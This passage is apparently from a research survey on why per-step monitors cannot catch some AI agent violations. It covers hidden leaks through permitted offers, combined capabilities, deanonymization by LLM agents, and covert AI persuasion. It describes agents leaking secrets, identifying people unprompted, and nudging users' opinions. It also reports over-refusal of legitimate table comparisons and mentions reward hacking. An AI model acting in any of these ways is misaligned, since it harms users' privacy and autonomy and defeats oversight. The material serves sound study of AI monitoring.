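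Under this condition, two runs with the same request and free slots must produce the same offer. The assistant's two runs break it because their offers differ even though only the hidden reason changed.

A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violations. For any run *t*, the set containing only *t* satisfies the condition, because *t* can only be compared with itself and the disclosures are the same. Every run is therefore compliant when taken alone, so flagging one would be a false alarm, and the monitor never flags anything.

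The proof is short because most of it follows from the definition of a false alarm. A second theorem by Pandey and colleagues addresses the objection that an alarm about a run isn't really false if the agent that produced the run leaks secrets. An honest assistant might pick a free slot at random, while a leaking one picks slot 11 only when there is an interview. Both will sometimes offer slot 11 for the same request with the same slots free. A monitor that receives only the request, the free slots and the offer has to treat the two assistants alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

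The second theorem assumes that the monitor cannot see the hidden reason or how the agent reached its decision. If an agent wrote "avoid slot 10 because of the interview" in its working notes, a monitor that read them could discover the leak from a single run. That alarm would count as false under the first theorem, but the user would welcome it. But a company could not rely on every leaking agent to write down its reasons.

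The honest assistant that picks at random breaks the purpose condition as written, because two of its runs can differ even though nothing secret influenced either of them. Language models' output is usually somewhat random, so Pandey and colleagues propose that, for these models, the offer must be statistically independent of the hidden reason, given the request and the free slots. Comparing runs can provide evidence about whether this condition holds but never certainty, since an agent might leak so rarely that no fixed number of runs would reliably reveal it.

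### Ways around the impossibility

The theorem matters only if the rules leave the agent a choice. If the assistant always has to offer the earliest free slot, a monitor with a list of the free slots can check each offer within a single run. The hidden reason then cannot influence a permitted offer.

Where the agent does have a choice, there are three ways to detect violations. The company can accept false alarms, compare runs while the agent is in use, or audit the agent later by running it in different contexts.

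Tracking confidential data through the system doesn't solve the problem. Some security tools label confidential data and block any message that contains labelled material. But the assistant takes the number 11 from the list of free slots, which it is allowed to share, so the message contains no labelled material.

The company can also prevent the leak by having the agent generate the offer without access to the private reasons. This requires an extra run of the agent, and the offer can't take the reasons into account in ways that would be good, such as leaving the user time to travel back from a hospital appointment.

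### How much a monitor has to record

The impossibility applies to a small part of what can go wrong. Pandey and colleagues divided authorisation failures into eight classes and asked what a monitor would have to record to catch each one. They looked for the shortest run or pair of runs in which every step is permitted but the steps together break the policy. To find it, they used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. On small models, they checked the solver's answers by listing every possible run.

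A monitor that records nothing beyond the current action misses all eight classes. Each further kind of record lets it catch one more class. For example, a record of the user's task lets it catch actions outside that task, and a running total lets it catch disclosures that together exceed the user's consent. With enough records of a single run, the monitor can cover seven classes, though one of them only with some false alarms. The eighth, the purpose condition, requires comparing runs. The exact count depends on how the researchers defined the classes, but the theorem about the purpose condition does not.

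The researchers then placed six kinds of guardrail on this scale, none of which compares one run with another. Human approval of each tool call covered none of the classes. CaMeL, which tracks the flow of data and limits what each tool may do with it, covered five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which also label data as confidential or untrusted, covered seven.

The researchers scored the guardrails from their published designs and didn't run any of them. The zero for human approval also reflects an assumption that the approver knows nothing about what the user wanted. A real user asked to approve deleting a live database may well refuse.

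### What the experiments show

Pandey and colleagues tested each of their nine AI judges on ten versions of the scenario, three times per version, for 30 trials per judge. The table gives the number of trials in which each judge objected.

| Judge | Leaking pair, one step at a time | Harmless pair, one step at a time | Openly bad step | Leaking pair, both runs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
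| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A judge that sees one step has no evidence of the leak, so it is right to let the step through. The low numbers in the first column therefore don't count against the judges. Kimi's three objections suggest occasional caution rather than detection, because it also objected once to the harmless pair.

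The last column shows that most of the judges can recognise the violation once they have the evidence. A monitor in use would have a harder task, because it would have to find or create a matching run, whereas the researchers had already matched the two runs. Llama's 17 out of 30 shows that a judge can miss the violation even when it has both runs.

Sometimes an ordinary program can make the comparison without a judge. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which treats the same problem in terms of probabilities, describes its own comparison, for example, as an equality test on one field across two runs of the same request. Larger patterns may require many more runs. According to *The Oversight Gap*, Stein and colleagues combined evidence from sets of 10 to 600 runs to detect abuse spread over many runs and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

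The calendar experiment tested a different kind of rule, a cumulative limit on how much the agent could share. Such a limit is a safety property, so the experiment supports keeping a history but doesn't test the impossibility theorem. A running total stopped an agent based on Qwen3-30B from sharing too much, while checking each action against the declared purpose gave only a small improvement that could easily be due to chance. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

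In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues kept the free slots the same in all 80 trials and varied only the hidden reason. They found no leaks, so the leak rate is below 3.7% per trial with 95% confidence.

The first analysis found a leak, and repeating it with different random seeds gave the same result. But the raw outputs showed that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. The software had been counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasings. This is why α must be chosen carefully, since a comparison that picks up irrelevant differences will produce false positives.

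The researchers built all the leaking runs themselves from small models of workflows, so how often agents leak this way in ordinary use is still unknown.

### Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

Two agents may together be able to cause a harm that neither could cause alone. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* with an example of only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*. Anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ can also obtain *f*, which is forbidden. For instance, *u*₁ could be access to customer records, *u*₂ the ability to email people outside the company, and *f* the ability to leak the records.

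Write cl(*A*) for everything that an agent can obtain if it starts with the capabilities in *A*. Then:

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

An inspector who tests the agents separately will pass both, because neither can reach *f* alone, even though they can reach it together. The word "both" in the rule is essential because, if every capability had only one prerequisite, the agents together could obtain only what at least one of them could obtain alone.

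Spera acknowledges that this phenomenon is not new, and security researchers have spent decades studying attackers who combine privileges. In principle, a company can easily catch it by listing the smallest dangerous combinations of capabilities and refusing any group of agents that together have one of them. But it is hard to know which combinations belong on the list and which agents will work together.

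The theorem therefore limits what a company can learn by testing components separately, but it does not limit a monitor that watches the whole system. Schneider pointed out that when several monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all of their rules.

Spera also examined 900 tool-using runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on two or more capabilities together. These were ordinary dependencies. In the paper's travel example, booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The figure shows that such combinations are common in this kind of work, but not how many are dangerous.

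### Rules that no program can fully analyse

Ray extends the theory to gates, which are checkpoints that keep a history and decide on each action before it takes effect. A perfect gate would stop every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to tell which runs have not yet broken the rule.

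The rule about payments and confirmations shows why irreversibility matters. Software that could hold back each payment until its confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a gate has to decide on the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may interfere with a run that would have obeyed the rule.

The theorem also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any factual questions in the rule. This is realistic for a spending cap, which needs only arithmetic. It is harder to achieve for a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, because something has to judge whether a text contains personal data. Ray tested small language models as judges of an agent's actions while attackers tried to misdirect the agent. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's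 calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%.

Even when a gate can enforce a set of rules, it may be impossible to analyse the rules in advance. One basic question is whether they could ever block anything, since rules that never do probably contain a mistake. Ray proves that if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is at zero, this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

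The reason is that two such counters can imitate any computer program, so someone could write rules that block an action exactly when the imitated program finishes. If a tool could always tell whether the rules would ever block anything, it could also tell whether any given program would ever finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it.

The question becomes decidable when the counters only go up and the rules compare each counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. Under a $250 cap, a total of $251 has the same consequence as a total of $9,000, so an analysis tool can treat all totals over the cap as one case. That leaves a finite number of cases to search. If each recipient has a separate cap, the tool needs to track only one recipient, because a violation for any recipient is enough to answer the question.

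Ray shows that the memory this analysis needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, though the analysis may still take a very long time. The group includes spending caps, quotas, requirements to log in before access, and bans on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission, so it covers many of the limits companies set on accumulation. A budget that subtracts refunds from the total spent is outside the group because its counter can decrease.

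A gate can still enforce a budget with refunds by adding or subtracting an amount at each step and comparing the result with the limit. The undecidable problem is working out beforehand what a set of rules will allow. The person who writes the rules can often analyse a particular set, or test it on examples, but no tool will give the right answer for every possible set.

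## Information gathering from harmless pieces

A spending cap is easy to enforce because a monitor can add up the prices of purchases, but it cannot total facts in the same way because they have no fixed value. An agent that gathers information during ordinary work can work out a secret from facts it was allowed to see. Noninterference does not address this problem.

A request to open a web page or search a staff directory changes nothing, unlike the `volumeDelete` request at PocketOS, which specified what it would destroy. Such a request is usually lawful, and it looks the same whether the agent is preparing for a meeting or building a file on someone. The harm comes from what the collected facts allow someone to infer or do, such as finding out who wrote an anonymous post and where that person lives.

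The agent can read five pages with five permitted calls and then infer the secret by combining the facts in its own text, without another tool call. The step that reveals the secret may therefore never reach the harness as a proposed action. Restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure, because anyone who has read a name will still know it.

### How many facts it takes to single someone out

One bit of information halves the number of candidates. A fact that is true of a fraction *p* of people gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fact true of one person in ten gives 3.3 bits. Singling out one of the world's 8.2 billion people takes log₂(8,200,000,000), or about 33 bits. Ten independent one-in-ten facts supply that much, since together they divide the population by 10¹⁰, leaving an average of 0.82 matches.

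Besides the person described, an average of 0.82 other people fit all ten facts. The chance that nobody else fits is therefore only about 44%, which is too low for a safe identification. An eleventh fact of the same kind raises that chance to 92%.

Facts about real people are rarely independent. Suppose that one person in ten lives in a certain region and one in ten speaks a certain language, but half of the region's people speak it. Someone who already knows the region learns only 1 bit from the language, not 3.3. If the first of the ten facts gave 3.3 bits and each of the other nine only halved the remaining candidates, the total would be 12.3 bits, and about 1.6 million people would still fit. An unusual combination gives more information than independent facts would. If only one in a hundred of the region's people spoke the language, it would give 6.6 bits.

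The searcher also seldom has to pick one person out of the whole world. An employer who knows that one of 1,000 employees wrote an anonymous complaint needs only 10 bits of information to identify the writer, or about three facts that are each true of one employee in ten.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite two well-known measurements. Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. This roughly agrees with the arithmetic, since 30,000 postal areas, 80 years of birth dates and two genders give about 31 bits of information, and singling out one person in the US requires 28. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in mobile phone data. No one of the four points does so alone, and to refuse the fourth, a checker would need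 information showing that the searcher already had the other three.

### Harmless questions to a database

Statisticians met this problem in databases that give totals for groups but keep individual records secret. Suppose a company's pay database blocks any query about fewer than five people. The legal department has 40 staff, and only one is a woman. A user asks for the department's total pay and then for the total pay of its men. Both queries are allowed because the groups are large enough, and subtracting the second total from the first gives the woman's pay.

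Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that the user doesn't need such a convenient department. Let the company have 1,000 employees, and let the database also refuse questions about more than 995 of them, since subtracting from the whole would give away the remainder. The user picks almost any group *T* of between 10 and 990 people, such as everyone hired before 2020. For a single employee *C*:

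pay(*C*) = pay(*C* or *T*) + pay(*C* or not *T*) − pay(*T*) − pay(not *T*).

The first two questions together count *C* twice and every other employee once. Subtracting everyone's pay from the sum of their answers leaves *C*'s pay. All four questions pass the size rule, and the same *T*, called a tracker, works for any employee.

The database could keep a history of each user's questions and refuse new ones that overlap too much with earlier ones. But two users could split the questions between them, and the history doesn't include what a user already knew.

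Another defence is to make every answer slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, worked out how wrong the answers need to be. In their model, each of *n* people has a secret that is either yes or no. A user may choose any group and learn how many of its members' secrets are yes, with an error of at most *E*.

1. The user writes down every possible list of secrets, and crosses out each list that disagrees with any answer by more than *E*. The true list survives.
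2. Take any other survivor, and consider the group of people whom the true list marks yes and the survivor marks no. Both lists are within *E* of the database's answer for that group, so their counts differ by at most 2*E*. The group therefore has at most 2*E* members.
3. The same holds for the people whom the true list marks no and the survivor marks yes. The survivor is therefore wrong about at most 4*E* people.

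With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the user gets at least 96% of the secrets right.

This attack needs an answer for every possible group, which is far too many questions to ask. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, a user can recover nearly all the secrets with roughly *n*(log *n*)² questions and a feasible amount of computing. To prevent this, a database of 10,000 people that allows that many questions must give answers that are wrong by something like √*n*, or 100 people.

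The user can choose the groups at random, so no question is aimed at anybody. Refusing any one question would make almost no difference to the result.

### What a privacy budget bounds

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a limit on this loss. The database adds random noise to each answer, and a number ε (epsilon) measures how much the answer may depend on any one person. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. For every set *S* of possible answers:

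Pr[the answer from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the answer from *D*′ is in *S*].

At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any answer at most 1.105 times as likely. Under the basic rule for combining answers, the ε values add up, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10. A database owner can set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering once it reaches that limit.

The total loss limits how far the answers can shift an observer's odds about one person's record, even if the observer knows everyone else's. Suppose an insurer puts the odds that a customer has a rare disease at 1 to 1,000. One answer can raise those odds to at most 1.1 to 1,000. A hundred answers, with a total loss of 10, can multiply them by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That would raise the odds to 22 to 1, which is close to certainty.

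The bound describes the worst case, and the real loss may be much smaller. A more refined rule gives a total loss of about 6.3 for the same 100 answers, with a one-in-a-million chance that the loss is higher. The insurer's odds would then rise to no more than about 1 to 2. Neither figure limits what the insurer can learn about people in general. If the answers show that most workers at a factory have the disease, the insurer can draw conclusions about a worker whose record was never in the database.

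A differential privacy budget depends on one party answering every question about the data and adding noise to the answers. An agent on the open web reads text without added noise from thousands of site owners, none of whom knows what the others have shown it. Lermen and colleagues point out that differential privacy was designed for structured databases, not for the kind of attack they tested.

### Agents that put names to anonymous records

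Removing names from data once gave reasonable protection in practice, because identifying the people in it took expertise and many hours. In a famous 2008 case, Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings published by Netflix to public profiles, using a method designed for the purpose. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do such matching from plain instructions.

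Each agent received 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings by one of those people, with errors added to the stars and dates. With only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. Claude 4.5 managed 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples, so GPT-5's advantage did not hold for agents in general. The classical method reached 60.2% when it allowed for date errors of up to 21 days, the size of the errors the researchers had added. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

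A second experiment tested whether agents identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues invented pairs of small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, and put exactly one person in both. The user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 5.

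The researchers then added a privacy instruction. The table gives averages over the three types of data. The task score measures whether the agent completed its assigned work.

| Model | Person identified | With the instruction | Task score | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% | 5% | 82 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 0% | 87 | 77 |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 7% | 97 | 92 |

The instruction worked well here, though it lowered task scores by 5 to 10 points. The drop was much larger when the user named a customer and asked the agent to find that person's anonymous record. With the instruction, Claude identified people 3% of the time, down from 98%, but its task score fell from 99 to 45 because it also refused legitimate comparisons between the tables.

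Each table had only ten rows, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents identify people by accident in real work. GPT-5 scored well on the same tasks while rarely identifying anyone, so the tasks did not require identifying the person, although the question about reviews and spending may encourage the agent to join the two tables.

Ko and colleagues also tested an agent with web access on real data. They gave it 40 old AOL search histories, chosen because the searches repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or interests, and could confirm ten of the identities it produced. Naming the person behind a history links them to every search in it, including any about illness, debt or divorce. The agent also identified one person from 30 masked chatbot conversations.

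Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a description of each person. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It declined to answer for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each correct name.

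In a separate test, an automated system matched LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When the researchers set it to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matches. A version of the classical Netflix method found 0.1%. The task became gradually harder as the pool grew. With 90% of answers right, the system found 68% of the matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

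The clearest evidence that extra facts help comes from a test on Reddit. Researchers split each person's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. The system found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These success rates would probably be lower for people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has little reason to hide personal details. They also used the agent to try to identify scientists from interviews that the publisher had partly redacted to protect their identities. The agent correctly identified 9 of 33, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

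A checkpoint could block an agent from printing a name, and Ko and colleagues found that models can often withhold names when instructed to. A monitor that reads the whole run could also detect an agent collecting clues about one person from many sites, but detection is harder when someone divides the work. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detection because their system consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are routine tasks for models. They suggest that websites limit bulk access to their users' posts, which would work even if no single request looked suspicious.

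### When a collection becomes a search

American judges have faced a similar question about the police. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search. Watching a car on a public road did not count as a search, so if each observation was judged separately, watching it for a month did not count as one either.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected that reasoning. The police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days without a valid warrant. The court held that the whole of a person's movements reveals far more than any one trip. For example, a visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests she may be pregnant. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory, after the way small tiles combine to form a picture.

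When the same case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court ruled against the police because they had physically attached the device to the car, but five justices also accepted that long-term tracking invades privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be.

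The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that nobody can say when a collection becomes a search. If one day of tracking is lawful and 28 days are not, a court has to decide when the tracking becomes unlawful. It also has to decide whether to add together records from cameras, phones and bank accounts, and whether a pause restarts the count. A police officer needs to know the answer before collecting the next piece of information, but nothing about that piece shows whether adding it would turn the collection into a search.

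The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) largely avoids the problem. After a robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first supplied locations without names, then up to two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally three identities. The government argued that two hours of records was too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, partly because even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and partly because the police could choose their two hours from a record of everyone's movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

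Justice Kagan's opinion applied the line-drawing objection to the government's own position. She asked whether police with six free hours could request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30, and whether state and federal investigations would get six hours each. A running total has the same problems when someone spreads the steps over several sessions or accounts. The Court solved them by allowing no free hours, so that a judge can examine each request.

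Law firm Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice, since so little data is now enough to trigger Fourth Amendment protection. In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026), Matthew Tokson welcomes the result but thinks the Court went too far in dismissing the duration of surveillance. A police officer may photograph a house from the pavement, but Tokson argues that a hidden camera watching the same house for months is different. The Court's solution protects location records from the first hour, but his example shows that it doesn't help when anyone may look at each piece of information.

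### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "any lawful use". Amodei (2026) explained the refusal on surveillance in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that powerful AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a complete picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

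Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, described the Defense Department's purchases of personal data in a court brief supporting Anthropic, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. Other parts of the department bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

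The evidence for the purchases is strong, because much of it comes from the government's own documents. The brief contains less evidence about how the military uses AI. Its clearest example of automated analysis is the border agency's use of software to study drivers' travel patterns and pick out vehicles for agents to stop. The groups also warn that AI could attach names to phone location data sold without names, and the results on four location points and cheap identification make this plausible. Amodei gave no example of the department using Claude for such work.

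Attorney General Todd Blanche makes the government's case in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, arguing that control over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that the armed forces face uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A government that answers to voters has a better claim than a company to decide what surveillance a country needs, and Congress could restrict the purchases.

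But "any lawful use" is a test for one action at a time. If each purchase and each search of the data is lawful, every step passes the test, however much the government learns in total. *Chatrie* doesn't clearly change this, because the police in that case demanded the records from Google rather than buying them on the open market.

Anthropic's condition concerns the total amount of surveillance, so it faces Kerr's objection. Amodei did not say how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass", and he supports lawful counterintelligence, which can involve the same lookups. A request to summarise one person's travel could be part of mass surveillance or lawful counterintelligence. To enforce the condition, someone would have to compare requests across many analysts and count the people being looked up.

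The courts have instead considered whether the government could punish the refusal. In March 2026 the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a company from defence contracts. Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, found that a parallel designation under another law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation on 25 September, with one of the three judges dissenting. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20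 November 2026), Morse expected the court to grant the request.

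## Persuasion and influence over people's decisions

Experiments so far suggest that a profile of someone, built from harmless facts, does little to help change that person's mind. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study of 19 language models and more than 42,000 people in the UK, in which tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. Models that put more facts in their answers changed more minds. An agent can therefore influence a stranger with ordinary, informative messages, which there is little reason to block at a checkpoint.

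### Persuasion, manipulation and dependence

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons or information they can inspect, while manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Some papers use the words differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both and calls the honest kind "rational persuasion". Most experiments don't separate the two, because a chatbot told to change someone's mind may mix sound reasons with invented ones.

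Dependence means relying on an agent so heavily that it becomes hard to decide or cope without it. It can develop even if the agent never tries to influence anyone.

Suppose someone asks an agent where to put their savings. The agent persuades them if it sets out the fees and risks fairly, and manipulates them if it invents a deadline to hurry the decision. If, after a year of good advice, the person has stopped reading the reasons and moves the money when told, they have become dependent on the agent. A well-informed checkpoint could block the message with the invented deadline. But it would have no reason to block any of the good advice, even though the person would now follow bad advice just as readily.

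Dependence isn't always harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that patients reasonably defer to doctors, and that people who use GPS lose little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. In their view, harm begins when people come to believe false things, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

A test for manipulation can measure a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics or its effect on what people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Google published some of the results earlier in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro.

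### How true and polite messages can mislead

Suppose there are ten relevant facts about whether a town should sell its waterworks, five on each side. Each fact in favour should double a reader's odds that the sale is a good idea, and each fact against should halve them. A reader who starts at even odds and learns all ten facts still has even odds. If a chatbot mentions only the five facts in favour, the odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and the reader is 97% sure that the sale is a good idea, even though every sentence the chatbot wrote would pass a fact-check.

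Warning users about how a chatbot chooses its facts could help them discount those facts, but may not be enough to prevent false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user and a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tends to validate what the user says. The user could become dangerously confident in a false belief, even when the chatbot was unable to make false claims or when the user was told that it might be sycophantic. The model does not measure how often this happens to real users.

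A persuader may not need to mislead anyone. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, then show them true evidence of the benefit. A shopping agent could do this by recommending good products that also earn its maker a commission. Each recommendation would be honest, but the agent's users might never hear of equally good products that pay no commission.

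Filtering out aggressive or emotional language wouldn't do much to limit AI persuasion. *Language models are persuasive* reviews two large studies in which the successful messages were mostly polite and full of evidence. In one, the researchers had told the models to argue that way. In the other, which compared several strategies, giving facts and evidence worked best.

Checking a single message also doesn't reveal how often an AI repeats a claim or how many people it reaches. The same true sentence about a town's waterworks has little effect if one resident reads it, but it may decide a referendum if a chatbot works it into conversations with half the town.

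When an AI does harm by persuading someone, the harmful act is that person's own choice, such as a vote, a payment or a resignation. The person carries it out, so there is no tool call for a checkpoint to hold. The checkpoint could only block the messages that came before the act, and a rule against every message that might change someone's mind would also block good medical advice.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

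*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can change minds. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

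The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, each did about eight hours of paid research, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, beyond any change in the comparison group.

| Persuader | Shift in points |
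|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

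The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human speed and length. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI wrote about 55 words after a 92-second wait, there was no measured difference between it and the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. Limiting speed and length would therefore reduce an AI's influence, but it would still be as persuasive as a coached champion, and many copies could work at once.

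The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. This comparison doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the change, but slowing the AI down reduced both the number of claims and the change in opinion, which supports that explanation. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

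In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that we may learn little about larger donations from fractions of a pound.

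Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the last experiment, the researchers found no lasting effect of either the AI or the human persuaders.

### Eight weeks of small nudges

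These participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone openly argued with them. The worry about gradual influence is that a chatbot might add small remarks to everyday conversations until opinions shift without anyone noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

They built a chatbot platform with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups had an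 ordinary chatbot. At the end, users in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in its group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. The remarks were also not very persuasive. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

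Even so, users with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably have more influence but would also be easier to catch.

### Do small nudges accumulate?

The result counts against the idea that a chatbot can quickly change public opinion with passing remarks. Whether the effects would build up over a longer period depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each week's remarks add an effect *e*, and a fraction *r* of the existing effect survives from one week to the next. After *n* weeks, the total is:

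*e* + *er* + *er*² + … + *er*ⁿ⁻¹ = *e*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

Let *e* be 0.01 standard deviations. If half the effect fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.02. If nothing fades, the total is 0.08 after eight weeks and 0.52 after a year, which is more than the effect of the open conversation.

There is some evidence that the covert effect fades over time. It was 0.099 among users who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one in the last week, and 0.034 overall. However, users' own behaviour determined which group they fell into, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

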